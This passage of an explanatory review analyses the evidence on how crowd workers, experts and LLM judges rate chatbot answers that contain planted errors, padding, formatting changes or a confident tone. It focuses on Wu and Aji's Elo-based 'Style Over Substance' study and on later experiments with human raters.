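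The evidence that raters preferred false answers to ungrammatical ones is much weaker. Answers with several major errors scored 1025 and answers with bad grammar scored 1015, a ten-point difference that corresponds to an expected win rate of 51.4%. That is well within the margin of error. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) simulated comparisons between models whose true strengths were set in advance. In one simulation, a model with a 51% chance of beating its rival finished 19 points below it, even after the ratings were averaged over 100 orders of the comparisons. (The ranking was correct when K, which sets the size of each rating change, was raised from 1 to 16.) Wu and Aji averaged over 10,000 orders, but reordering the same judgments can't make up for having too few of them.

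Answers with one minor factual error beat ungrammatical answers by a clear margin, 1074 to 1015, so it is literally true that the crowd preferred some factually wrong answers to ungrammatical ones. But a 100-word answer with one wrong name may well be better than one with five or more serious language errors, so this isn't much of a criticism of the raters.

Raters may also have preferred longer answers because they were following instructions. As Wu and Aji acknowledge, their criteria included the level of detail, and an answer with twice as many words usually has more of it, so a rater could have had good reason to mark down a 50-word answer. Choosing a longer answer whose extra detail is false is harder to justify, though a rater who didn't notice the errors would have had no reason to discount that detail.

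Wu and Aji describe their human raters as indecisive because the answers' ratings stayed close to the starting value of 1000. But the crowd workers called a tie in only 9.3% of comparisons. The ratings stayed close together because the workers' choices largely cancelled out, which could happen if they had firm but opposing tastes or if they clicked more or less at random.

Random clicking would pull every preference toward 50%. If half the judgments were random, the crowd's 59% preference for correct answers over those with major errors would represent 69% among the remaining judgments, and its 67% preference for long correct answers over short ones would represent 83%. The length effect would still be larger, so carelessness can explain why the penalties were small but not why raters penalized short answers more than false ones. Elo ratings can't separate careful workers from careless ones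 because they give every judgment the same weight. In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) identify this failure to account for differences in rater ability as a general weakness of Elo rankings of language models.

### What the experts preferred

The experts rated answers with several major errors at 892, compared with 1029 for short correct answers and 1108 for ungrammatical ones. At those ratings, they would be expected to prefer the short correct answer to the one with major errors about 69% of the time, and the ungrammatical answer about 78% of the time. The published paper's abstract still claims the reverse, that raters prefer false answers to short or ungrammatical ones.

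But there were only 200 comparisons, an average of three for each pair of versions. The 83% in the table is therefore mostly inferred from how the correct answers and the answers with major errors did against other versions. Boubdir and colleagues warn that such inferences can be unreliable unless people have compared every pair thoroughly.

Wu and Aji defend the sample by noting that every version was compared at least 28 times, and that the US Chess Federation considers 25 games enough to assess a player. Under the federation's current rules (Glickman and Doan 2025, *The US Chess Rating system*), a rating does count as "established" after more than 25 games, but a new player's rating can move much faster than it would under Wu and Aji's fixed K of 32. For the first eight games, the federation calculates the rating that best fits the player's results. After that, K depends on experience,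 and a player with the equivalent of six earlier games who plays four more has a K of 80.

Versions in the expert sample averaged 33 comparisons each. With K fixed at 32, a rating that starts at 1000 covers only about four-fifths of the distance to its eventual level in that many comparisons, so a version that belonged at 1150 would typically have reached about 1120. Because the ratings were still too close to 1000, the experts look less decisive than they were, and this effect alone would make 83% an underestimate.

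The calculation used for the crowd, adjusted for the smaller sample and the pull towards 1000, gives a standard error of about 60 points for the difference between two expert ratings. The 270-point gap between correct answers and those with major errors is well beyond that, as is the 216-point gap between ungrammatical answers and those with major errors. The 137-point gap between short correct answers and those with major errors is only just large enough to be convincing. Answers with several minor errors scored 1024, almost the same as short correct answers and 84 points below ungrammatical ones. These differences are too small, given the sample, to show which kind the experts preferred.

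How much the experts cared about length is unclear because two published results are inconsistent. Wu and Aji report that experts chose the longer answer in 51.9% of the comparisons that had a winner, and call them the judges least biased towards length. In the Elo ratings, however, the experts put short versions an average of 154 points below long ones, compared with 93 for the crowd. If the sample contained the usual mixture of lengths, a gap that large implies that the longer answer should win at least 60% of comparisons overall. The same calculation for the crowd gives a figure within one percentage point of the 57.1% that Wu and Aji report. They don't explain the discrepancy for the experts.

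The experts rated the two answers as tied in 20% of comparisons, about twice as often as the crowd. They also chose the second answer 89 times and the first 71 times, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

### What counted as an error

The questions make it hard to say what counts as a false answer. According to a copy of the question set on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, the four categories that Wu and Aji kept contain ten questions each. One category is entirely alternative history, such as what would have happened if the Beatles had never formed. Another includes a question about whether we have a moral obligation to explore space. An answer to either question can include false statements, but its main claim can't be checked against a reference work.

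Other questions do have factual answers, and some are quite technical. Wu and Aji wanted questions that the general public could understand and answer, but they kept questions about the basics of quantum computing and how the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9 works. A worker who couldn't recognise an error about gene editing may never have studied it.

GPT-4 largely determined the difference between minor and major errors, because the instructions for "several minor errors" and "several major errors" differed only in the word "minor" or "major". Both allowed invented names, wrong numbers, incorrect facts and incorrect suggestions.

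The published examples for the question about stress show how uneven the results were. The version with minor errors recommends ten hours of sleep and meditation with John Zen. Ten hours is more than most adults need, but the advice is more debatable than false. No well-known teacher is called John Zen, but a rater would have to search for the name to find that out, and even then might assume he was a local instructor. Raters who let these details pass had not necessarily overlooked them.

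The version with major errors has the opposite problem, because its advice is obviously bad even without checking a source. It recommends ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix, and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. If many of the answers with major errors were like this, the crowd's 59% is hard to explain by missing knowledge and suggests that many workers hardly read the answers. The experts' 83% may then be a poor measure of their ability to catch a plausible mistake.

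Because every version was written from scratch, the answers differ in incidental ways. Some of these differences should average out over 40 questions, but others may not, because inventing names and numbers for a false answer tends to make it sound more specific. If raters preferred specific advice, that preference would have hidden part of the penalty for errors throughout the study.

Some of the language errors also obscured the meaning. Wu and Aji asked GPT-4 to include two or three small mistakes when writing as an advanced learner of English, but the published example about stress has at least seven in five sentences. This imaginary learner's short answer about conflict at work advises "differing emotions to minimize encounters", which doesn't mean anything. A rater who marked it down could have been objecting to missing content as much as to poor English.

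### GPT-4 and Claude-1 as judges

Wu and Aji also gave all 5,280 comparisons to two automated judges, GPT-4 and Claude-1. They included Anthropic's Claude-1 because GPT-4 might favour its own answers. Developers have since replaced both 2023 models, so their results are now mainly of historical interest.

| Version | GPT-4 Elo | Claude-1 Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct but short | 1096 | 1052 |
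| One minor error | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor errors | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling errors | 1213 | 1126 |
| Grammar errors | 771 | 904 |

The models distinguished between the versions far more sharply than people did. GPT-4's ratings imply that a correct answer would beat one with several major errors about 97% of the time, and Claude-1's ratings imply 88%.

Even so, the paper's main claim about grammar fits GPT-4 and Claude-1 better than either group of people. Both models rated answers with several major errors above ungrammatical ones, GPT-4 by 90 points and Claude-1 by 75. They also preferred an answer with several minor errors to a short correct one, but rated the short correct answer above one with major errors. They chose the longer answer about two-thirds of the time.

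GPT-4 could identify an error in an answer and still choose that answer. In one comparison about conflict at work, the longer answer recommended an "Ollivander Method", a trust-building ritual for finding a magical solution. In its explanation, GPT-4 linked the name to Harry Potter and called the reference confusing. It still chose the answer because it was more detailed than the short one with the meaningless advice about emotions. In a much larger test, *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, 2025) later found that automated judges prioritized style over factual accuracy and safety.

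The two models agreed moderately well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51. Agreement between people and models, and between the crowd and the experts, was only slightly better than chance, at 0.08 to 0.14. The experts' overall ranking looks sensible, but their choice on any particular pair of answers was a poor guide to what another judge would choose.

### Separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language

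Wu and Aji collected a second set of judgments on three separate criteria, because an overall choice doesn't show how a judge weighed a false claim against helpful detail. Accuracy covered factual correctness and logical consistency, helpfulness covered relevance and depth, and language covered clarity, grammar and tone. They calculated an Elo rating for each criterion and called the method the Multi-Elo Rating System. The idea of using separate criteria came from machine translation research, where evaluators often judge whether a translation reads well separately from whether it keeps the meaning.

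These are the ratings for accuracy alone:

| Version | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1056 | 1180 | 1200 |
| Correct but short | 963 | 1040 | 1158 |
| One minor error | 1026 | 1090 | 1120 |
| Several minor errors | 1036 | 1044 | 993 |
| Several major errors | 1030 | 963 | 794 |
| Spelling errors | 1028 | 1121 | 1139 |
| Grammar errors | 1015 | 1076 | 1018 |

GPT-4 did much better when judging accuracy than when judging answers overall. In its overall judgments, the short correct answer scored 386 points below the long correct one and also below the answer with several minor errors. For accuracy, it scored only 42 points below the long correct answer and above every version with factual errors. Ungrammatical answers rose from 771 overall to 1018 for accuracy, well above answers with major errors. Bad grammar still lowered their accuracy scores, even though it doesn't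 make a claim false.

Part of the improvement came from asking about each criterion in a separate query. When Wu and Aji asked GPT-4 to judge all three criteria at once, it again rated answers with one minor error as more accurate than short correct ones, by 1221 to 1146. They suspect that the criteria influence one another when a model assesses them together, even if it is instructed to treat them independently.

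*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) describes the separate ratings in *Style Over Substance* as a significant improvement in the reliability of evaluations. That description fits GPT-4 but not the crowd workers. Their accuracy ratings imply that they would choose the correct answer over one with several major errors only 54% of the time, compared with 59% when they judged overall quality. The 26-point gap between the two answers' accuracy ratings is small enough to be due to chance. The crowd workers also rated the short correct answer at 963 for accuracy, 93 points below the long correct answer and only 8 points above a short answer with several major errors.

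Separate ratings can help only when a judge notices an error but lets other qualities outweigh it, as GPT-4 did with the Ollivander Method. If the crowd workers had noticed the errors but forgiven them, the penalty should have grown when they were asked only about accuracy, and it didn't. This suggests that most of them either missed the errors or weren't looking for them, so a small penalty may not reveal anything about their priorities.

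Answering all three questions on one page may have made the workers' accuracy ratings less reliable, as combining the questions in one query did for GPT-4. But this can't be the main reason for the workers' results, because even with the combined query, GPT-4 rated answers with major errors almost 480 points below correct ones for accuracy.

The crowd's language ratings also suggest inattention. Raters can recognise bad grammar without doing any research, as in the ungrammatical answer about stress, which begins "Deal with stress, you can do exercise regularly". Yet the crowd rated ungrammatical answers only 45 Elo points below correct ones for language, which means the correct answer should win 56% of the time. The figure is 66% based on the experts' ratings and 99% based on GPT-4's.

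## Do other experiments find that ordinary readers mark down false answers?

They do, but the size of the penalty varies widely. In several experiments since 2024, people have read one answer at a time and rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. True answers average close to 4 in all of them, while false answers average between 2.3 and 3.7. The penalty ranges from 0.15 to 1.7 points. Wu and Aji's crowd workers, who hardly distinguished correct answers from ones with major errors, are therefore not typical of ordinary readers, though at least one other experiment found a similarly weak effect.

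### Rating short answers for accuracy

Readers did fairly well at marking down false answers in a 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues. Its 54 questions came from TruthfulQA, a public set of 817 questions for testing whether models repeat popular misconceptions. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, wrote both the true answers and the versions with minor and major fabrications.

Of the 419 participants, the 207 who saw no warning rated true answers 3.98 on average, minor fabrications 3.29 and major fabrications 2.56. They marked major fabrications down by 1.42 points, about twice as much as minor ones (0.69).

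Even so, answers with a minor fabrication scored above 3, the midpoint of the scale. That could be a fair mark for a mostly correct answer, or it could be the average of two groups who reacted very differently. If people who missed the error rated the answer like a true one, at 3.98, and people who noticed it gave a 2, an average of 3.29 would mean that only about 35% had noticed. Under the same assumption, about 72% would have noticed a major fabrication.

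The other 212 participants saw a general warning about fabricated answers. They rated minor fabrications at 3.13 and major ones at 2.30. Their ratings of true answers stayed at 4.00, which suggests that the warning did not simply make them distrust everything. The warning gave no facts about any of the questions, so the lower ratings probably came from people who already knew enough to doubt an answer or had found its wording odd, and who took their doubts more seriously after the warning. The effect was modest. The penalty for minor fabrications rose from 0.69 to 0.87, and these answers still scored above the midpoint.

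Several features of this experiment could make its participants look better than Wu and Aji's crowd. They were judging accuracy, so an answer could not earn marks for being detailed. The answers were short, so there was little correct text around an error, and the false statement in a short answer is often the answer itself. The high proportion of false answers may have made people more watchful. The major fabrications also tended to have sensational wording, which could put off readers who didn't know the facts. Without sham edits in a similar style, we can't tell how much of the 1.42-point penalty was for falsehood and how much was for the sensational wording.

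### More believable falsehoods

Later experiments used better models to write the false answers. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, recruited 600 Americans through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and analysed the ratings of 560 of them. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 each wrote some of the answers. Each person rated nine answers of two or three sentences. Three answers were true, three had minor errors and three had major ones. The researchers checked every false answer by hand, then ran the automatic check they had used in 2024.

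Some participants had web search results. The 191 without them rated true answers 3.98 on average, the same as in 2024, but rated answers with minor errors 3.66 and answers with major errors 3.01. The penalty for a minor error was 0.32, less than half the earlier figure, and the penalty for a major error fell from 1.42 to 0.97.

The most likely reason is that newer models write more believable falsehoods, though changes in the participants and the number of answers per person could also explain it.

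Participants also rated their confidence in each judgment. Without search results, their confidence averaged 3.91 out of 5 for true answers, 3.74 for answers with major errors and 3.53 for answers with minor errors. The answers with minor errors seem to have made people hesitate, even though people rated them almost as highly as true ones.

A third experiment from the same group studied refusals, in which an AI system declines to answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared refusals with true and false answers, and took more care than before to make the true and false answers alike. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first wrote a true answer in two short sentences, based on TruthfulQA's reference answer. The researchers then gave the models the true answer and told them to change some important information, keep the result believable and stay within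 two short sentences.

The researchers compared each false answer with the reference answer themselves, then repeated the automatic check with two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3. The first 36 questions to pass became the test set. One asks whether American lawyers can lie on a client's behalf. The true answer says they cannot, because strict ethical rules forbid dishonesty. The false one says they can sometimes bend the truth and may exaggerate details if it helps the case.

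The 599 participants, also Americans recruited through Prolific, each saw 18 questions. One group received nine true answers and nine false ones. The other four groups received refusals in place of either two or four of the answers, with or without an explanation, and the remaining answers were still half true and half false. The answers appeared as if a chatbot were typing them, although the researchers had prepared them in advance. Nobody saw two versions of the same answer.

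True answers averaged between 3.86 and 3.98 for accuracy across the five groups, and false answers between 3.05 and 3.16. False answers scored 0.75 to 0.92 points lower, and refusals had no detectable effect on this gap. People again marked down false answers substantially, but their average rating was still slightly above the midpoint of the accuracy scale.

The penalty was slightly smaller for people with a higher need for cognitive closure, a measure of how much someone dislikes uncertainty. It was 0.72 for people one standard deviation above the average and 0.93 for those one standard deviation below.

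Participants also rated how satisfied they were with each reply, which is closer to the overall judgments that developers collect. False answers scored between 0.69 and 0.81 points lower than true ones for satisfaction, nearly the same gap as for accuracy. This suggests that ordinary readers penalise falsehood even when the question isn't about accuracy, but the evidence is weak because the same people were also rating the accuracy of the same answers, and the instructions said the study was about how well users judge accuracy.

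False answers averaged about 3 for satisfaction, whereas refusals averaged between 1.2 and 1.9. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. The averages don't quite establish this, because they combine people who spotted the error with people who believed the answer, and those who believed it would naturally be more satisfied with it than with no answer. To find out whether people prefer an answer they know is wrong, the researchers would need to look at satisfaction only among those who gave the answer a low mark for accuracy.

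### When accuracy ratings barely move

The largest experiment of this kind found by far the smallest penalty for false answers. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question. The participants came from the polling company YouGov's online panel, and all used generative AI at least monthly. Each person saw one answer, had to spend at least 30 seconds on it, and then rated its accuracy.

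There were only three questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer of roughly 30 to 80 words:

| Question | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| How to care for a snake plant | Water sparingly, in indirect sunlight or partial shade | Water every day, in direct sunlight |
| Acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed with a force of 4 N, without friction | Divides force by mass to get 2 metres per second squared | Multiplies force by mass to get 8 metres per second squared |
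| Dose of labetalol for high blood pressure | Starts at 100 mg twice daily | Starts at 500 mg twice daily |

The incorrect advice would probably kill the plant, and the incorrect starting dose of the drug is five times the correct one. Yet readers rated correct answers 3.78 for accuracy on average and incorrect ones 3.63, a difference of 0.15 points, or 0.16 standard deviations. A randomly chosen rating of a correct answer would be higher than one of an incorrect answer only about 55% of the time, counting ties as half. The accuracy ratings from Wu and Aji's crowd imply almost the same figure, 54%, for correct answers against those with major errors.

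Most of the screenshots also showed signs of the chatbot's confidence or its sources, since the experiment was about how to design such signs. Among the answers with confidence signs, Warren and colleagues found no evidence that the penalty depended on the topic. This is surprising for the physics question, because anyone who remembers that force equals mass times acceleration can check the answer without looking anything up. But the incorrect version also misstated the law, so a reader who only vaguely remembered it might have found the working consistent.

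The participants then learned whether the answer was correct and rated the chatbot again. Before they learned this, people who had seen a correct answer trusted the chatbot only 0.08 standard deviations more than those who had seen an incorrect one. Afterwards, the difference was 1.94 standard deviations. People cared a great deal about the error once they knew about it, so indifference to accuracy can't easily explain the small difference beforehand. The second set of ratings probably exaggerates how much they cared, because the question focused their attention on whether the answer was correct.

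The sample is large enough to estimate the average penalty precisely for these three questions, but the errors in them may not be representative of those that readers meet elsewhere.

### The accuracy ratings side by side

All four experiments used five-point scales from inaccurate to completely accurate, so the penalties for false answers are reasonably comparable in points. Standardised differences are less comparable, because some of the published standard deviations are for each person's average over several answers and others are for single ratings.

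| Experiment | Raters | Length of answer | Planted error | False answers each person saw | True answers | False answers | Rating penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues, 2024, no warning | 207 | Short | Minor | 12 of 18, both kinds | 3.98 | 3.29 | 0.69 |
| Same group | 207 | Short | Major | As above | 3.98 | 2.56 | 1.42 |
| Same experiment, with warning | 212 | Short | Minor | 12 of 18, both kinds | 4.00 | 3.13 | 0.87 |
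| Same group | 212 | Short | Major | As above | 4.00 | 2.30 | 1.70 |
| Nahar and colleagues, 2025, no search results | 191 | 2–3 sentences | Minor | 6 of 9, both kinds | 3.98 | 3.66 | 0.32 |
| Same group | 191 | 2–3 sentences | Major | As above | 3.98 | 3.01 | 0.97 |
| Nahar and colleagues, 2026 | 599 | 2 sentences | Important information changed | 7 to 9 of 18, as many as true ones | 3.86–3.98 | 3.05–3.16 | 0.75–0.92 |
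| Warren and colleagues, 2026 | 5,151 | About 30–80 words | Wrong advice, method or dose | 0 or 1 of 1 | 3.78 | 3.63 | 0.15 |

The first three experiments in the table are not fully independent, because they come from one research group and draw on the same set of questions. In both 2025 and 2026, the researchers started from the first 84 suitable questions in TruthfulQA and kept the first ones that passed their checks, so the two sets probably overlap heavily. The agreement between the experiments shows that the result is repeatable with this kind of question, but different questions could produce a different penalty.

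### What best explains the different results

The question people answered may partly explain why Wu and Aji's results differ from those of the 2024 experiment, since someone rating accuracy has no reason to reward length or a pleasant style. But asking about accuracy clearly isn't enough to make people mark down false answers. Warren and colleagues asked about it and found almost no penalty. Wu and Aji also asked about it in their second set of judgments, where the penalty for major errors was no larger than in the overall ratings.

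The same comparison counts against two other simple explanations. Warren and colleagues used short answers and showed them one at a time, so neither condition guarantees that readers will catch a false answer.

There is much better evidence that the penalty depends on how believable the error is. In both experiments that included minor and major errors, the same people rated both kinds, in answers to the same pool of questions, and marked down the major errors roughly two to three times as much. Believability could also explain why the penalties were smaller after the researchers switched to newer models. It is less clear what makes an error believable. A major fabrication contradicts more of what people know and may also sound stranger, and none of these experiments varied the two separately.

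Readers' knowledge also affects how much they mark down false answers. *Catch Me if You Search* shows this directly, because search results nearly doubled the penalty for minor errors in the same set of answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used deliberately difficult questions, each of which fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. When the model gave neither sources nor an explanation, participants agreed with 78.2% of its incorrect answers and 67.2% of its correct ones. After an incorrect answer, they were also more confident and spent slightly less time on the task.

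The paper attributes this reversal to the choice of questions, and doesn't claim that people generally prefer false answers. If most people already lean towards the wrong answer, a model that repeats it will seem right to them. Whether a planted error lowers or raises ratings, and by how much, therefore depends partly on whether it contradicts or confirms what readers believe. Few readers probably had a firm belief about the starting dose of labetalol, which may be why a fivefold error lowered ratings so little.

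Believability and knowledge together explain much of the pattern, but several other explanations remain untested. One is the number of answers each person sees. Participants in the three experiments by Nahar and colleagues rated between nine and 18 answers, so they could compare them and decide what deserved a 2 or a 4. Warren and colleagues' participants saw only one answer and had nothing to compare it with, a limitation the researchers mention. Reading a ridiculous answer may also make someone more sceptical of the next one. Experimenters could test this by giving some people one answer and others a dozen, then comparing how both groups rated the first and last.

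The raters also differed. Wu and Aji used Amazon Mechanical Turk, Warren and colleagues used a polling panel, and Nahar and colleagues used Prolific and removed people who failed attention checks in the two later experiments. Careless rating shrinks any penalty for false answers, but no two of these groups rated the same answers, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results it explains.

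The accuracy ratings also don't show what happens in long answers, because none of the four experiments used answers of more than about 80 words. A reader who marks down a false answer of two sentences might easily miss the same claim in the middle of a page. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of chatbots that ask clarifying questions before they answer, comes closer because it planted faults in answers of several paragraphs, but its figures show how often participants noticed the faults, not how they rated accuracy. When the chatbot had asked no questions, participants named the fault in 38% of the faulty answers while requesting changes. They reported noticing the specific problem in 50%, or 73% including answers in which they only suspected that something was wrong. A vague suspicion might be enough to lower a rating from 4 to 3 on a five-point scale, so accuracy ratings could reflect some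 doubts that a count of named errors would miss.

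## What happens to ratings when content is removed, padded, reformatted or made more confident?

Besides planting errors, experimenters can change an answer without making any of it false, by cutting a passage, adding words, rearranging the layout or making the tone more confident. A careful rater should mark an answer down when it loses something the reader needed, but should give no credit for padding and shouldn't believe a claim more because it appears in a bulleted list. Researchers have tested length and tone in experiments with people, while much of the evidence on omissions and formatting comes from answers that nobody altered.

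### Removing content

Suppose the experimenters delete the sentence about the Earth's gravity from the Moon answer. The remaining sentences are true and still explain why we always see the same side. A reader who has never wondered why the Moon rotates exactly once per orbit won't notice that anything is missing. Readers can notice an omission only if they already have an idea of what the answer should contain.

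A source document can show people what a complete answer should contain, but they still disagree about what is missing. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to judge answers to questions about articles. The relevant information was often spread across several sentences. Three language models, including GPT-4, answered the questions, and two human experts answered some of them. The researchers selected eight workers who gave well-reasoned judgments, and five of them judged each answer. With the article in front of them, the workers decided whether the answer was complete or missing minor, major or all relevant information. They also listed the missing sentences and explained their choice.

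Across about 12,600 annotations, the workers called the answer complete 67% of the time. They judged that it lacked minor information in 11% of annotations, major information in 4%, and all relevant information in 18%. Their agreement on whether an answer was complete had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.328. Combined with the 67% figure, this implies that two workers would agree about 70% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. If one worker found an answer incomplete, a second would do so only about 55% of the time. These figures include the answers with nothing relevant in them, which should have been easy to recognise.

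Workers disagreed partly about how much an omission mattered. Several pointed out that one answer failed to mention that sherpas might not return, but they disagreed over whether this was a minor or major omission. A worker who considered a missing detail trivial could also have called the answer complete. Wadhwa and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to genuine differences of opinion.

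Because the omissions were natural rather than planted, we can't calculate a detection rate. The workers judged GPT-4's answers complete 81% of the time, which could mean that it left out very little or that its omissions were hard to notice.

Omissions are a practical problem in medicine, where some clinicians use AI tools to draft notes from recorded consultations. In *For the record*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 studies of AI-assisted clinical documentation. They report that omissions accounted for most errors in the notes and may be especially hard to identify, because the clinician has to notice what is missing. In the figures they cite, 3.45% of transcript sentences were wrongly left out of the notes, and 1.47% of note sentences were hallucinations, with no basis in the consultation.

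Omissions were less likely than hallucinations to be serious. Evaluators classed 16.7% of omissions as major, meaning they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 44% of hallucinated sentences. Major omissions made up about 0.6% of transcript sentences, and major hallucinations about 0.6% of note sentences. A transcript usually has many more sentences than the note, so major omissions could still be more common. The review also found that average quality ratings did not consistently match clinical safety, and that notes scored higher for organisation and readability than for accuracy. However, it relies mainly on simulations and single-site studies, and does not compare detection rates for the two kinds of error.

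Experiments that shorten a text can be hard to interpret. The navigation study by Zhao and colleagues averaged the results for removed, repeated and reordered phrases together. Wu and Aji's crowd workers marked down 50-word answers, but raters can see that an answer is short without knowing what it leaves out. A better test would replace the deleted passage with a harmless sentence of the same length, such as one repeating that the Moon always shows us the same side. If ratings still fell, it would be because raters noticed that content was missing.

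### Adding length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether longer explanations make an answer seem more likely to be correct. A language model first chose its answer to a question, then wrote explanations of different lengths for it, so the length could not affect whether the answer was right.

The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version, with a median of nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence. The questions came from a set of multiple-choice exams and a trivia collection, and the researchers chose them so that the models answered 50% to 63% correctly. Each of the 179 participants saw 40 questions, with one explanation for each, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

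People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. The Bayes factor was more than 100 for short explanations over none. For long explanations over short ones it was 25, meaning that the results were 25 times as probable if length made a difference as if it made none. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence, so these figures don't show how large the effects were.

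Long explanations made people more confident without helping them recognise which answers were wrong. Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a person was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers separated right from wrong much better, at about 0.75 to 0.78.

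The participants had little chance of checking the answers. Most lacked specialist knowledge, and the researchers told those with trivia questions not to look anything up. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the answers differed, the participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. The result may not apply to raters who know the subject.

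The long explanations also contained more reasoning, so they were not simply padded. It is reasonable to find an answer more convincing when it gives more reasons, but here the reasons were little help in telling right answers from wrong ones, because the wrong answers had them too.

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, a study of automated judges, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested edits that were closer to pure padding. They had a language model add a few explanatory or transitional phrases to an answer without changing its meaning. In their published example, additions such as "Looking carefully at the passage" lengthened a 28-word answer to 44 words. They also made shortened versions of answers, and the one in this example had 19 words.

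To check that these changes preserved quality, six computer science graduate students compared altered answers with the originals. Three students rated each of 250 pairs on a scale where 3 meant the two were equivalent. The altered answers averaged 2.94 for overall quality, with a margin of error of about 0.07, and 6.3% of individual ratings put them below the originals.

The average rating near 3 may not mean that padding failed to impress these students, because Xu and colleagues do not specify whether the 250 pairs contained lengthened answers, shortened ones or both. If both, a preference for length would have raised some ratings and lowered others, leaving the average near 3. One of the automated judges did score this way, adding 0.16 points on a ten-point scale for lengthening and subtracting 0.60 for shortening. The students also saw each altered answer beside its original, which made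 it much easier to recognise that the extra words added nothing.

Longer answers also tend to score better when nobody has altered them. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that crowd workers' overall scores rose with answer length until repetition became a problem. This is only a correlation, and the longer answers may have contained more useful information.

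### Changing the formatting

Headings and lists can make an answer easier to use, so a careful rater might reasonably give a well-organised answer a higher overall score, even though the layout doesn't make its statements more accurate. The cleanest way to test the effect of formatting is to change only the layout and ask raters about accuracy as well as overall quality.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, made pairs of answers that could test how formatting affects human ratings, but they gave them only to automated judges and reward models. They took answers containing a feature such as bold text or a list and removed only that feature, producing 200 pairs for each feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list about 76% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

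Their evidence about people comes from about 50,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena. The answers that visitors preferred were more likely to contain bold text, lists and exclamation marks, but they were also longer, averaging 192 words compared with 160 for the losing answers. Some of the apparent preference for formatting could therefore be a preference for length. For example, 18.5% of winning answers contained an exclamation mark, compared with 15.8% of losing ones. That is about 1.17 times as many, but the winning answers were also 1.20 times as long, so they had more room for exclamation marks.

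The organisation that ran Chatbot Arena tried to separate these influences statistically. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking of models changed after the researchers adjusted for length and formatting. They extended the Bradley–Terry formula to

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)))

Each *x* measures how much more of a feature answer A has than answer B, and each *β* measures how strongly that feature goes with winning votes. Arena, as the site is now called, lists four features in this first version: length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Other rankings use similar corrections, such as the one for length, formatting and loading time described in Scale AI's 2025 *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

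These corrections help compare models, but they don't show that formatting itself wins votes. A model may write a longer, more structured answer when it has more to say, and voters may prefer that answer for its content. The formula would then attribute some of the content's value to length and formatting. When Arena later applied the same approach to positive and negative sentiment, it acknowledged that the analysis "remains observational" and that cheerful answers might also be better.

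Xu and colleagues ran experiments with human raters, although they did not vary headings, bold text or lists. In one test, they inserted citations or "citation needed" tags into answers without changing the prose. Three graduate students compared 250 altered answers with the originals and gave them an average of 2.96 for overall quality, where 3 meant equivalent. In another test, answers carried a note claiming that most earlier reviewers had liked or disliked them, and the average was 2.97. People seemed to ignore the notes, but one automated judge lowered its score by an average of 1.56 points out of ten when the note was unfavourable.

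This is weak evidence that people ignore such additions in ordinary use, because the students again saw each altered answer beside its original. The effects of favourable and unfavourable additions may also have cancelled out in the averages. Ignoring the citations wasn't necessarily good judgment either, because a language model had been told only to make them plausible, and raters should object to a reference that doesn't exist. Showing each person only one version from each of Zhang and colleagues' pairs would test formatting more directly.

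### Changing the tone

A confident tone is useful evidence if the writer is usually right when confident. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the models' explanations and had the models write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the answer. Every answer appeared with all three levels of confidence, shown to different people, so the tone gave no information about whether the answer was correct.

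People were most confident in an answer when its wording expressed certainty and least confident when it expressed uncertainty, with Bayes factors above 100 for each step in all three experiments. Participants had no way of knowing that the tone was uninformative. In the cases where the tone happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

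The instruction to sound unsure sometimes also changed the reasoning. One question concerned two carts that collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that they then have the same velocity, but in its long, unsure explanation it suggested that they might move in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Some readers may have lost confidence because of the bad argument rather than the tone.

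Warren and colleagues varied the signs of confidence or sourcing that accompanied a chatbot's answers. Labels showing confidence or sources produced the highest ratings for accuracy and trust, but the differences were small. Before people learned whether the answer was correct, the type of sign and the answer's correctness had similarly little influence on their trust, explaining about 0.3% and 0.2% of the variation, respectively.

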